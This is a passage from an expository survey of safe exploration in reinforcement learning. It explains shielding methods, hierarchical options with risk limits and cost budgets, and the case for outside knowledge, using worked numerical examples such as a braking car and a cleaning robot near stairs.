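A designer might hope to skip the backward calculation and simply check whether the next step would cause a violation. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

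v² / 2b = 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 m,

where v is the speed and b the braking rate. Now put an obstacle 15 m ahead, with no room to swerve, and let the shield check one step of 0.1 seconds. The car will cover about 1.5 m in that time and hit nothing, so the check passes it. It would even pass an action that made the car go faster. Yet a collision is already unavoidable. If the car brakes fully from that moment, it still hits the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s, or 31 km/h.

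Checking more steps ahead helps only if the shield checks far enough to catch danger while it can still be avoided. The car takes three seconds to stop, so the shield has to check about 30 steps, and the robot's battery may require several hundred. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens. Their backward calculation has no fixed cutoff, so it finds dangerous states however early they occur.

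### Shields that allow some risk

The classical shield guards equally against every event in its model, however unlikely. If the robot's wheels might slip by any distance at any moment, no position on the landing is safe, so the shield keeps the robot off the landing entirely. In some environments, it would leave no safe action.

Probabilistic shields, which Jansen and colleagues described in 2020, use the probability of each transition instead. Könighofer and colleagues explain a version with a horizon of h steps and a risk threshold ε. Let m_k(s) be the smallest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s. It equals 1 if s is unsafe. For other states m₀(s) = 0, and

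m_k(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each. The shield allows an action if the agent could still keep the risk at or below ε afterwards by acting as safely as possible.

In a demonstration, a simulated drone had to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead. With ε at 3% or 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield. With ε at zero, it had the fewest violations but took a long detour around the buildings, which lowered its reward.

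This kind of shield does not keep the risk of the whole task below ε. Suppose the robot's short cut across the landing carries a 10% chance of a fall, and ε is also 10%. The shield allows the short cut because the robot could behave perfectly afterwards. If the robot crosses safely, the shield allows the short cut again for the same reason. After four crossings, the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but accept it because the alternative, which takes earlier risks into account, tends to be conservative and hard to compute.

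Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by giving the agent a risk allowance that it carries from step to step. The allowance, q, starts at the limit for the whole task. Whenever the agent acts, it must also assign an allowance q′ to each possible next state, so that

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q.

No state may receive less than the smallest risk achievable from it. An unsafe state therefore always uses up an allowance of 1.

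If the limit is 10% and each crossing of the shortcut carries a 4% risk, the first crossing must satisfy 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × q′ ≤ 0.10, which leaves an allowance q′ of at most 6.25%. A second crossing reduces the allowance to about 2.3%, which is too little for a third. The shield correctly blocks the third crossing, since three crossings would carry a total risk of 11.5%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent trained in this way has at most the stated probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. In their largest test, a game like Pac-Man with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the limit was a 1% chance of meeting a ghost, and the shielded agent stayed within it throughout training. The shielded agent earned clearly more reward than constrained policy optimization or PPO with a Lagrange multiplier in every test problem. It learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent in only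 two problems, where the direct route led through lava.

The limit applies to each episode, so it would still permit an average of five meetings with the ghost over the 500,000 steps of training, or 500 full episodes. The method also assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

### Rules and sensors in place of a full model

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, require less knowledge. Their designer writes rules such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9", and sensors estimate how likely it is that an obstacle is there. A logic program combines the two into P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then reweights the agent's policy π:

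π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, a′) · π(a′ | s),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′.

Suppose the sensors give a 0.8 probability of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating is unsafe with probability 0.9 if there is one. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the policy would accelerate or brake with equal probability, and braking is always safe, the overall probability of a safe action is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The shield therefore reduces the probability of accelerating from 50% to 0.14 / 0.64, or about 22%.

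Because the formula is differentiable, the learning algorithm can take the shield into account when it updates the policy. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty for policies that remain unsafe after reweighting. They compared the method with ordinary PPO and with a shield that rejects unsafe actions. With imperfect sensors that were more than 99% accurate, their agent committed 51% fewer violations than PPO and 24.5% fewer than the agent with the rejecting shield. Its return was also slightly higher than theirs. That is a good result for a method that needs no transition model, but about half of PPO's violations remained.

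### Backup policies and barrier functions

A simulator can replace the table of dangerous states. In model-predictive shielding, the designer supplies a backup policy, such as full braking for a car. Before each action, the shield simulates that action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated car stops before the obstacle, the real car carries out the action. Otherwise, it switches to the backup policy.

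If the car is again travelling at 15 m/s, 25 m from the obstacle, keeping its speed for 0.1 seconds would leave 23.5 m. That is more than the 22.5 m it needs to stop, so the shield allows it. At 23.5 m, another such step would leave only 22 m, so the car brakes at once and stops with a metre to spare. It can always stop in time because the previous check confirmed that braking from its present position would work.

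This makes a long lookahead practical. The shield runs one simulation of about 30 steps instead of trying every sequence of actions. With five possible actions at each step, there would be nearly 10²¹ sequences. For the battery, the backup policy could be to drive straight to the dock, and simulating 400 steps of that is not much harder. But the method needs an accurate simulator and a backup policy that ends somewhere the agent can safely stay. It also blocks states from which a better manoeuvre, such as swerving, would have saved the car. If the dynamics are random, a single simulation is not enough, a problem Li and Bastani addressed in 2020.

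Other shields need only a learned model or a simulator whose workings the designer cannot inspect. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) describes both kinds and extends a method that checks the agent's policy in a learned world model. Such a method provides only probabilistic guarantees.

Control barrier functions suit machines whose equations of motion are known. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in states from which the machine can stay safe. For the car, h can be the distance that would remain after full braking, which is the distance to the obstacle minus v²/10. The shield allows an action only if

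h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(present state),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative.

Let κ = 0.1, with steps of 0.1 seconds. At 40 m from the obstacle, h is 17.5 m and may fall by 1.75 m in one step. Keeping a speed of 15 m/s reduces h by 1.5 m, so the shield does not interfere. At 35 m, h is 12.5 m and may fall by only 1.25 m. The shield then makes the smallest change that meets the condition, braking at about 0.8 m/s². The car slows gradually, without an emergency stop at the last moment.

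The difficulty is finding an h that accounts for the limits of the motors and brakes, so that some available action always meets the condition. This is easy for a car on a straight road but hard for a walking robot. Cheng and colleagues combined barrier functions with reinforcement learning in 2019. Researchers are also developing other shields for continuous movement. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that real robots need safety rules that cover continuous states and actions.

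### Learning what to block

When the designer has neither a model nor a simulator, the agent can learn a safety critic, which estimates future safety penalties, or the probability of staying safe, after a given action. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan et al., 2020) trains a critic to estimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. The critic first learns on a task where failures are acceptable, then excludes actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold while the agent learns a new task.

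When an action immediately causes a failure, the critic's training target is 1. Otherwise, the target is the critic's own estimate for the next state and action, multiplied by a discount factor γ. The estimated risk can therefore spread backwards from the collision to the point where the car should have braked, without anyone writing down the braking equation.

Discounting weakens this warning over long delays, just as it weakens a late penalty. With γ = 0.99, a 5% risk threshold would allow an action that is certain to cause a failure 400 steps later.

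More recent work tries to recover a formal guarantee. *ProSh* (2025) combines a learned critic with a risk allowance like the one in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield. Its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and the theoretical results cover only deterministic environments. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues train a similar critic to judge whole options instead of single actions.

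### If the model is wrong

The most serious objection is that a shield's protection depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by 2.5 m/s² instead of 5. The car then needs 45 m to stop. A shield that assumes dry conditions will let the car come within 22.5 m of the obstacle at full speed, and the car will crash at more than 10 m/s.

Yang and colleagues observed something similar in a racing game, where the safety sensors detected grass near the car but did not account for the car's inertia. Even with perfect sensor readings, the agent with the rejecting shield drove onto the grass 18% more often than an agent with no shield. Yang and colleagues' own agent used the same sensors but could sometimes take an action rated as unsafe, and it reduced violations by 50%.

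Defenders reply that a shield needs only a cautious model, which is easier to obtain than an exact one. For a car, the designer can assume that the roads are always wet, though the car will then drive more slowly. The model can also leave out everything irrelevant to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) calls the need for an approximate model the method's main downside, but concludes that building one is worth the effort where safety matters.

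The reply is convincing for water tanks and brakes, where engineers know the worst case, but weaker for a household robot that has to recognise a cat. Könighofer and colleagues concede that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Their open questions include how to obtain a reliable model and how to keep guarantees in a changing world. Researchers first tried shields in computer games and have only recently applied them to robots and self-driving cars.

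### The cost of looking far ahead

A second objection concerns computation. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of having their logic shield look more than one step ahead in a game like Pac-Man. In this table, the circuit is the compiled logic program, and the violations are normalised.

| Steps ahead | Sensors needed | Size of circuit | Evaluation time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
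| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not reported |

Looking further ahead made the agent safer, but looking four steps ahead was impractical. A car at 15 m/s would travel about 400 m in 27 seconds, and it needs to look 30 steps ahead.

Not every shield requires so much computation. The classical calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, and the designer runs it once, before training. The probabilistic version in Könighofer and colleagues' survey takes time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps, so doubling the horizon only doubles the computing time. For these shields, the obstacle is the number of states. In the game that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used, each coin that could be present or absent doubles that number, so 50 coins would multiply it by about 10¹⁵. They omitted the coins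 from the safety model because coins do not affect whether a ghost catches the agent, which left a little over 100,000 states. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

### What a blocked agent does not learn

Blocking actions also limits what the agent can discover. A shield that is too cautious may block the best route, as it did for the drone with a risk threshold of zero. Könighofer and colleagues add that experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise.

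Replacing actions can also distort what the agent learns. Suppose the robot chooses to move forward at the stairs, the shield makes it turn left, and it then finds a dirty tile. If the algorithm credits the reward to moving forward, the robot learns to choose the stairs. Yang and colleagues note that, for similar reasons, an agent behind a rejecting shield may never find the best policy, even if the shield has perfect information. Crediting the action the robot actually took, or offering the agent only safe actions from the start, avoids this problem. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields often speed up learning because the agent spends no time on disasters. In their test with a second, hostile drone, the shielded agent learned in a fraction of the time and never collided.

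The agent may still come to depend on its shield. Saunders and colleagues' Atari agents caused catastrophes again after the human overseer stopped blocking them. Alshiekh and colleagues considered penalising the agent for every unsafe choice that the shield replaces, but found that this does not guarantee a safe final policy. The shield therefore has to stay on after training. For a classical shield this takes little computation, because at each step it only looks up which actions the present state allows.

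## The case for dividing long tasks into options and subgoals

A person who sends a robot to clean the upper floor thinks about rooms and leaves the thousand or so wheel movements to the robot. Some researchers want the agent to make decisions at the level of rooms too. If each decision covers a room, a 1,000-step task becomes perhaps ten decisions, which should be easier to learn. This approach is called hierarchical reinforcement learning because an upper policy chooses what to do next and a lower one carries it out. It also gives the designer a natural point for a safety check, just before a long behaviour starts.

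### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the approach its standard form. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state it reaches.

One of their examples is a robot's docking routine. The robot may start it only where it can see the charger, and the routine ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. The routine's policy does not have to cover the rest of the house, so it is easier to write or learn. An option can also have a time limit. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so the agent can mix single actions with longer behaviours.

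Decisions now take different amounts of time, and a decision process of this kind is known as a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues prove that any ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed set of options forms one. The best value the agent can achieve from state s by choosing among its options then satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one state through the values of later ones:

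V(s) = max over options o of E[r + γᵏ V(s′)].

Here k is the number of steps the option lasts, r is the discounted reward over those steps, and s′ is the state where the option ends. If every option lasts one step, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

Suppose cleaning the hall takes 20 steps, earns 12 points after discounting and leaves the robot in a state worth 45. With γ = 0.99, this option is worth 12 + 0.99²⁰ × 45, or about 48.8. Cleaning the bedroom takes 100 steps, earns 30 points after discounting and leaves the robot in a state worth 50, so this option is worth 30 + 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 50, or about 48.3. The robot should clean the hall first.

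Options do not give a distant harm more weight, because of the factor γᵏ. A flat battery 400 steps away has the same small weight whether the robot gets there by 400 actions or by four options of 100 steps each. But with options the robot can learn about the harm sooner. In the simplest learning methods, each update corrects the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next, so a correction needs at least 400 updates to travel back through 400 actions, but only four to travel back through the four options.

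Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could move in four directions, though a third of its moves went the wrong way, and it had eight ready-made options for reaching a doorway. Planning with single actions extended the area with correct values by one cell per round of calculation, whereas planning with options gave every state an accurate value after two rounds when the goal was a doorway. Agents that learned by trial and error also reached the goal much sooner with options, even in their first episode.

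The options helped less when the goal was in the middle of a room, where no option ended. In that case, an agent that had only the doorway options did worse in the long run than one that could also take single steps. Options also cannot raise the best achievable return, since an agent can always reproduce them one action at a time. Sutton and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set can slow planning.

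### Why holding a choice explores further

Options can also take an agent farther when it acts at random. If a robot in a long corridor moves one tile left or right at random at every step, most of its moves cancel out. After n independent moves, its typical distance from the start (the root mean square) is √n, so 10,000 steps take it only about 100 tiles. If it instead holds each random choice for 25 steps, it makes 400 choices of 25 tiles each and typically ends up 25 × √400 = 500 tiles away. In general, holding each choice for m steps multiplies the typical distance by √m.

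Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, turned this into a method by changing one detail of epsilon-greedy exploration. When their agent explores, it picks a random action and repeats it for n steps, where n is drawn with probability proportional to 1/n². About 61% of the draws last a single step and about 2.5% last 25 steps or more. Some biologists have proposed that foraging animals follow this pattern of mostly short moves and occasional long ones.

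The method raised the median score of R2D2, a strong learning agent, from 16.4 to 17.8 relative to human play across 57 Atari games. The agent's average shortfall from human scores dropped from 0.102 to 0.077, which suggests that the gains came largely in games where it had been weak. Agents that earn a bonus for novelty often did better still on the games that are hardest to explore, but they did considerably worse on the others.

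Purposeful options help more than repeated actions. A robot moving at random had about one chance in a trillion of making the 20 moves back to its dock. If it instead chooses among four options at each of four waypoints, and each right choice covers five of the moves, its chance of getting all four right is (1/4)⁴, or one in 256.

### Faster progress towards the stairs

Holding each choice for longer makes the robot more likely to reach the far end of the corridor, whether a dock or a staircase is there. If an unguarded staircase is 100 tiles from the start and the robot wanders for 1,000 steps, it has about a 0.16% chance of reaching the edge when it chooses afresh at every step, and about a 53% chance when it holds each choice for 25 steps. Dabney and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect their method to do significantly worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy in a grid full of "mines"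 that end the episode.

The robot also reconsiders less often, since it makes 40 decisions during those 1,000 steps instead of 1,000. If it starts a 25-tile run towards the edge from ten tiles away, it will fall before it can make another decision. Learning how long to hold an action helps only if the duration depends on the action. *TempoRL* (2021) describes an earlier system called FiGAR, in which a second policy decides how many times to repeat an action without considering which action it is. That would be a poor design near a staircase, where a 25-tile run is harmless only if the robot is moving away from the edge.

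Sutton and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the agent interrupt an option. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if continuing is worse. This can improve on its original plan. But the comparison uses estimated returns, so it protects the robot only from stairs it has already learned are bad. A shield that checks every action could also run inside an option, but it would need to look far enough ahead.

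The risk therefore depends largely on what the options contain. Holding a random wheel command for 25 steps is reckless. An option such as "drive to the next doorway and keep away from the edge" is fairly safe to choose at random if its policy is reliable. With a good set of such options, an agent can experiment with the order in which it visits rooms, using movement policies that someone else has already worked out. It also experiments less often. With ε = 0.1 and 25-step options, it makes about four random choices in a 1,000-step run instead of 100.

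### Penalising unpredictable outcomes

If an agent has to learn its options from scratch, nobody has checked them. The option-critic architecture (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017) learns both the options' policies and their stopping rules from reward. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) adds a penalty for unpredictable outcomes, which is meant to make the agent visit undesirable states less often while it learns.

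Their penalty uses the temporal-difference error, which measures how far an outcome departs from the agent's estimate:

δ = r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o, a).

Q(s, o, a) is the return the agent expects from action a during option o, and U(s′, o) is the return it expects once it has arrived in the next state. The agent then maximises

Q(s₀, o₀) − ψ E[δ²],

where s₀ and o₀ are the state and option at the start of the episode, and ψ sets the weight of the penalty. Once the estimates are accurate on average, E[δ²] is the variance of the error, so a high value means that outcomes are erratic.

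Jain and colleagues tested this in a version of the four-room grid with a patch of ice. Each icy cell gave a random reward between −15 and 15, ordinary cells gave 0, and the goal gave 50. The average reward on the ice was the same as elsewhere, so an agent that only maximised its expected return had no reason to avoid the patch and took the short route across it. With ψ = 0.05, the agent went round the ice, and its returns varied less over 200 repetitions of the experiment.

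They then trained agents with four options each on three Atari games. The best setting of the penalty raised the average score in all three, from 2,285 to 2,711 in Ms. Pac-Man, from 761 to 925 in Amidar and from 16,881 to 17,642 in Q\*bert. But as with any fixed penalty, it was easy for a designer to choose a bad setting. In Q\*bert, ψ = 0.05 gave the best score, but ψ = 0.15 reduced it to 1,478 and ψ = 0.25 to 298.

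Low variability is also different from respecting a constraint. Suppose one route always causes exactly 20 bumps, while another causes either none or ten with equal probability. Only the second route meets a budget of 15, and it does so in every run. But the first is perfectly predictable, so once the robot correctly predicts 20 bumps, there is no error and the penalty disappears.

The penalty can also rank dangers in the wrong order. A harmless gamble between winning and losing one point has a mean squared error of 1. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 15 points has a mean squared error of about 0.2, so the agent would incur a larger penalty for the gamble. Pleasant surprises also count against an option as much as unpleasant ones. The ice experiment avoids these problems because it was designed so that the undesirable cells were exactly the unpredictable ones.

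### Judging a whole option before it starts

Ascari and colleagues keep an explicit safety rule instead. Their method, Probabilistic Option Shielding, extends the logic shield of Yang and colleagues from single actions to whole options. The original shield uses rules and sensor readings to calculate the probability that an action is safe.

Let p(s, a) be the probability that action a is safe in state s. The safety of an option o that starts in state s₀ and runs for T steps is the average, over all the ways the option might unfold, of the product of these probabilities:

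S(s₀, o) = E[p(s₀, a₀) × p(s₁, a₁) × … × p(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁)].

For a given sequence of states and actions, the product of the probabilities that each step is safe is the probability that all of them are, assuming safety at one step is independent of safety at another.

To calculate S without listing every possible sequence, take out the first step. It is safe with probability p(s, a) and leads to a state s′. With probability β(s′) the option stops there, nothing more can go wrong during it, and the remaining factor is 1. Otherwise the option continues, and by definition the rest of it is safe with probability S(s′, o). Therefore

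S(s, o) = E[p(s, a) × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × S(s′, o))],

where the average covers the option's choice of action and the way the environment responds. Ascari and colleagues prove that if no option can last longer than N steps, applying this equation repeatedly to any initial guess gives the exact answer after at most N rounds.

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can use a safety critic to learn S from experience. After each step, it evaluates the expression inside the average for the state it reached, then moves its estimate for the previous state partway towards the result. The equation depends on the option, not on how the agent chooses among options, so the agent can learn from experience gathered under any upper-level policy.

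The equation contains no discount factor, so it gives distant dangers full weight, unlike the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues. If an option is certain to break the rule at its 400th step, its safety at the start is zero. But S measures safety only until the option ends. An option that cleans the far bedroom perfectly but leaves the robot with too little charge to return would have a safety of 1, unless the rules cover battery charge.

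Two invented options show what the longer view adds.

| | Safety of the first step | Safety of each of the next nine steps | Safety of the whole option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.904 |
| Option B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |

A is about three times as likely as B to end in a violation, so B is the correct choice. A shield that checks the whole option selects B, but one that checks only one step selects A, because 0.99 is more than 0.97.

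Like the shield for single actions, this one only reweights the agent's choices, so the agent can still choose the less safe option even when the shield ranks the options correctly. If the agent was equally likely to choose A or B, it will now choose A with probability 0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.97), or about 48%. The chance of a violation falls only from 6.3% to 6.2%, whereas always choosing B would lower it to 3%. Reweighting works much better when an option is almost certain to fail. If A had a safety of 0.01, the agent would choose it about 1% of the time.

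### The LogiCity experiments

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent drives from a fixed start to a fixed goal and earns a reward of 1 on arrival. An episode ends if the agent breaks a safety rule. Half of the episodes, chosen at random, take place during school time, when pedestrians occupy cells along the shortest route.

The large map has 43 × 43 cells and a limit of 800 steps. It contains a military zone that is always forbidden, so the safe route includes a long detour. The small map has 23 × 23 cells and a limit of 250 steps. It simulates inertia by giving the agent a 30% chance at each step of having to repeat its last move, so an agent that turns away late may still hit a pedestrian. On both maps the agent has four options, one for each direction, which take it to the next intersection.

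Ascari and colleagues compared their agent with five others, all trained with PPO. One chose single actions with no protection, and another chose single actions behind the one-step logic shield. The other three chose among the same options as their agent, one with no safety mechanism, one with a fixed penalty for violations, and one with a Lagrange multiplier. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. They trained their critic in two ways, either before the agent began to learn the task or at the same time. The table shows how many fewer violations their agent committed.

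| Compared with | Map | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options, no safety mechanism | Large | nearly all avoided | 87% fewer |
| Options with a Lagrange multiplier | Large | nearly all avoided | 83% fewer |
| Options with a Lagrange multiplier | Small | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Options with a fixed penalty | Small | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Single actions, one-step shield | Small | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

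The shielded agent also learned to reach the goal on both maps. Of the five other agents, only the unprotected one with options and the one with a Lagrange multiplier did so consistently on the large map. The agent with the one-step shield had few violations there but never solved the task. Ascari and colleagues also tried six fixed penalties on the large map, from 0.1 to 1, and the agent's return was zero with each of them.

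The researchers tuned the Lagrangian agent on each map by trying 16 combinations of cost limit and step size and keeping the one with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. On the large map, this setting still produced about 770 violations per run in the tuning tests, so an 83% reduction would leave roughly 130. Larger step sizes cut the number to between 200 and 350, but the agent then mostly failed to reach the goal. The researchers used the basic rule for adjusting the multiplier, so a faster-reacting rule, like that of Stooke and colleagues, might have narrowed the gap.

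The conditions suited the shield because Ascari and colleagues supplied options that worked, assumed the safety rules were correct and gave the agent noiseless sensors. An option that drives into an occupied cell is then almost certain to break the rule, which is when reweighting works best. A household robot with a faulty stair sensor would face many more doubtful cases, like A and B above.

The figures for the pretrained critic also need care, because Ascari and colleagues count violations over the whole run but do not state whether that includes the pretraining. The critic learns from moves an agent has made, and an untrained agent collecting that experience on the same map would have hit pedestrians. In principle, the agent could stop before each collision, since the rules already give a step onto an occupied cell a safety of zero. The critic that learned during the run is the better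 guide to exploration risk, and its agent avoided between 75% and 87% of the violations.

### Keeping a budget from the upper level

Option shielding checks one option at a time, whereas a cost budget covers the whole task. The upper level could give each lower-level behaviour its own share of the budget. Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023) considered this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* but decided against it. Costs are continuous, so there are infinitely many combinations of subgoal and budget share to learn. It is also hard to divide a budget without making some shares too strict and others too generous. Finally, a lower-level policy rewarded for getting close to its subgoal may stop just short of it to reduce cost.

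The HiLiTE method applies the budget only at the upper level. The lower level earns a reward only for reaching a subgoal, minus a fixed multiple of the expected cost, so it tries to reach every subgoal at the lowest cost it can.

The upper level has to know roughly how much of the budget is already gone. For this it uses a backward cost value, an idea from Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020). An ordinary value estimate looks forward to the end of the task, while a backward one estimates the cost accumulated between the start and the present state. The upper level then requires

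B(s) + F(s) − c(s) ≤ d,

where B is the backward cost, F the forward cost, c the expected cost of the stretch that begins now, and d the budget. Both B and F include the present stretch, which is why the formula subtracts it once.

Suppose the budget is 30 bumps, and the robot has caused an average of 12 by the time it reaches the bedroom door. If it crosses the cluttered side of the room, it can expect 8 more bumps there and 15 afterwards. B is then 20, F is 23, and the total is 20 + 23 − 8 = 35, which is over the budget. If it follows the wall, it can expect 3 more bumps there and 10 afterwards. The total is then 15 + 13 − 3 = 25, so the robot is allowed to go that way.

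Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that the agent can learn B from ordinary experience, without running the task in reverse, if every lower-level attempt ends after a finite number of steps. But B is an average, so on an unlucky run the robot might reach the door after 25 bumps while B still includes only 12 for the journey so far. The method limits the expected number of bumps over the whole task but does not track how many have occurred in the current run.

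In a four-room grid where each visit to a pit counted 10 toward a limit of 30, HiLiTE was the only constrained method that stayed within the limit, and it earned as much reward as an unconstrained hierarchical agent. Two flat methods, which had no upper level, exceeded the limit. In another grid, the agent earned 5,000 for reaching the goal with a key and 1,000 without it. The flat methods stayed within limits of 60 and 90 there but earned far less than HiLiTE, which earned almost as much as the unconstrained agent.

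The flat methods, however, had no subgoals, while the hierarchical agents in the second grid had either three or seven, one of which was the key. Some of HiLiTE's advantage may come from the information in the subgoals rather than from how it handles cost. A fairer test would give the flat methods the same information in another form, such as a small reward for picking up the key.

### Searching for a route within the limit

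Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, mention a cleaning robot that has to avoid the stairs and save enough charge to return to its dock. They argue that a limit on expected cost is not always suitable for such tasks, because the owner wants the chance of a stranded robot to be low. Their method, CoSHRL, plans with the whole distribution of possible costs:

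1. A lower-level policy practises short trips between nearby points all over the map. The agent learns how long each trip takes and how likely each total cost is.
2. For a distant goal, the upper level grows a tree of waypoints from the start. It adds a link only if the cost of the whole path up to that point stays within the limit.
3. It selects the shortest path it has found to the goal, and the lower-level policy drives from one waypoint to the next.

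The limit applies to the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and with α = 0.1 it is the average over the worst tenth of cases.

Suppose a path consists of two independent trips, each with a cost of 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The total cost is 0 with probability 0.81, 10 with probability 0.18 and 20 with probability 0.01. The average is 2, well within a limit of 10. The worst tenth of cases consists of the 1% with a total of 20 and a further 9% with a total of 10, so its average is (0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 10) ÷ 0.1 = 11. This exceeds the limit, so the planner rejects the path at α = 0.1.

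This way of adding up costs works only if the trips are independent. If a faulty sensor makes both trips go wrong, the total is 20 in one case out of ten, so the worst tenth averages 20 instead of 11. The planner would then underestimate the danger by almost half.

Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL in a simulated maze where each step in a hazardous area added a cost of 1. CoSHRL reached the goal in nearly every attempt, while two flat methods with cost constraints almost never did. With cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, CoSHRL exceeded the limit in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs. The researchers then made the cost of each hazardous step random (0, 1 or 2) and tested three values of α with a limit of 10. The table also includes SORB, a hierarchical planner that ignores costs.

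| Planner | Average cost in the worst share α | Runs costing more than 10 | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, α = 0.9 | 8.5 | 16% | 47.8 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 11% | 48.6 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.1 | 12.1 | 7% | 48.6 |
| SORB | no limit | 30.5% | 53.0 |

The strictest planner's paths were less than 2% longer than the least strict planner's, but it exceeded its limit of 10, with an average of 12.1 in the worst tenth. Lu and colleagues attribute this to approximations in the learned distributions, which cut off the rare, very high costs that a strict limit is meant to control. In a second maze, where the agent had only camera images, it reached the goal more than 95% of the time and exceeded its limit in 2% to 5% of runs.

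CoSHRL can also change its limit without retraining. An owner could lower the limit from ten bumps to four, and the robot would only have to search for a new route. The Lagrangian agents described earlier learn a policy for one limit and would have to train again if it changed.

### Where the short behaviours come from

CoSHRL applies its limit only to the finished route. Its lower-level policy trains without any constraint, on trips between random points across the whole map, including the hazardous parts. In a real house, it would learn the cost of the landing by practising at the top of the stairs. HiLiTE trains its lower level to keep costs down, but the lower level still has to incur some costs before it can estimate them. Ascari and colleagues assume that the options already exist and leave learning them safely to future work.

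Supporters of the approach can answer that a short behaviour is much easier to make safe than a long one. An engineer can write a docking routine by hand, or test it a thousand times in an empty room, and the robot can then use it in every later task. A shield that cannot check 1,000 steps ahead may be able to check the 20 steps it takes to drive to the next doorway.

Practising options separately may also expose the robot to less risk. If it needs ten options of 20 steps each to work in a house, and practises each one 1,000 times, it takes 200,000 steps. Practising the full 1,000-step task 1,000 times takes a million. At a risk of 0.1% per step, the options would lead to about 200 violations and the full task to about 1,000. A flat policy would probably need more than 1,000 runs, which would add to its total. But 200 falls on a staircase would still be far too many. The saving is useful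 where someone can put up a gate or a soft mat for the practice, or can write the most dangerous options by hand.

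## The case that safe exploration needs knowledge from outside

Some researchers argue that no algorithm can explore an unknown environment safely using only the evidence it gathers, so some knowledge must come from outside. A person who lays a mat at the foot of the stairs before a robot practises already knows that falls do damage. A cost function, the model behind a shield and a set of tested options also contain knowledge that the robot did not gather.

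### Two doors

Suppose the cleaning robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a familiar room, where it can earn half a point per step indefinitely. It has never been through the right door. In one version of the house, that door leads to a better room, worth one point per step. In the other, it leads to a cellar where the robot earns nothing and from which it can never escape. The hall looks the same in both versions.

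A robot cannot guarantee both that it will find the best policy and that it will stay out of the cellar, because the first requires opening the right door and the second requires leaving it shut. More computing power does not help, because the only evidence that could show which choice is better is behind the door. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related problem, called "Heaven or Hell", in which the agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

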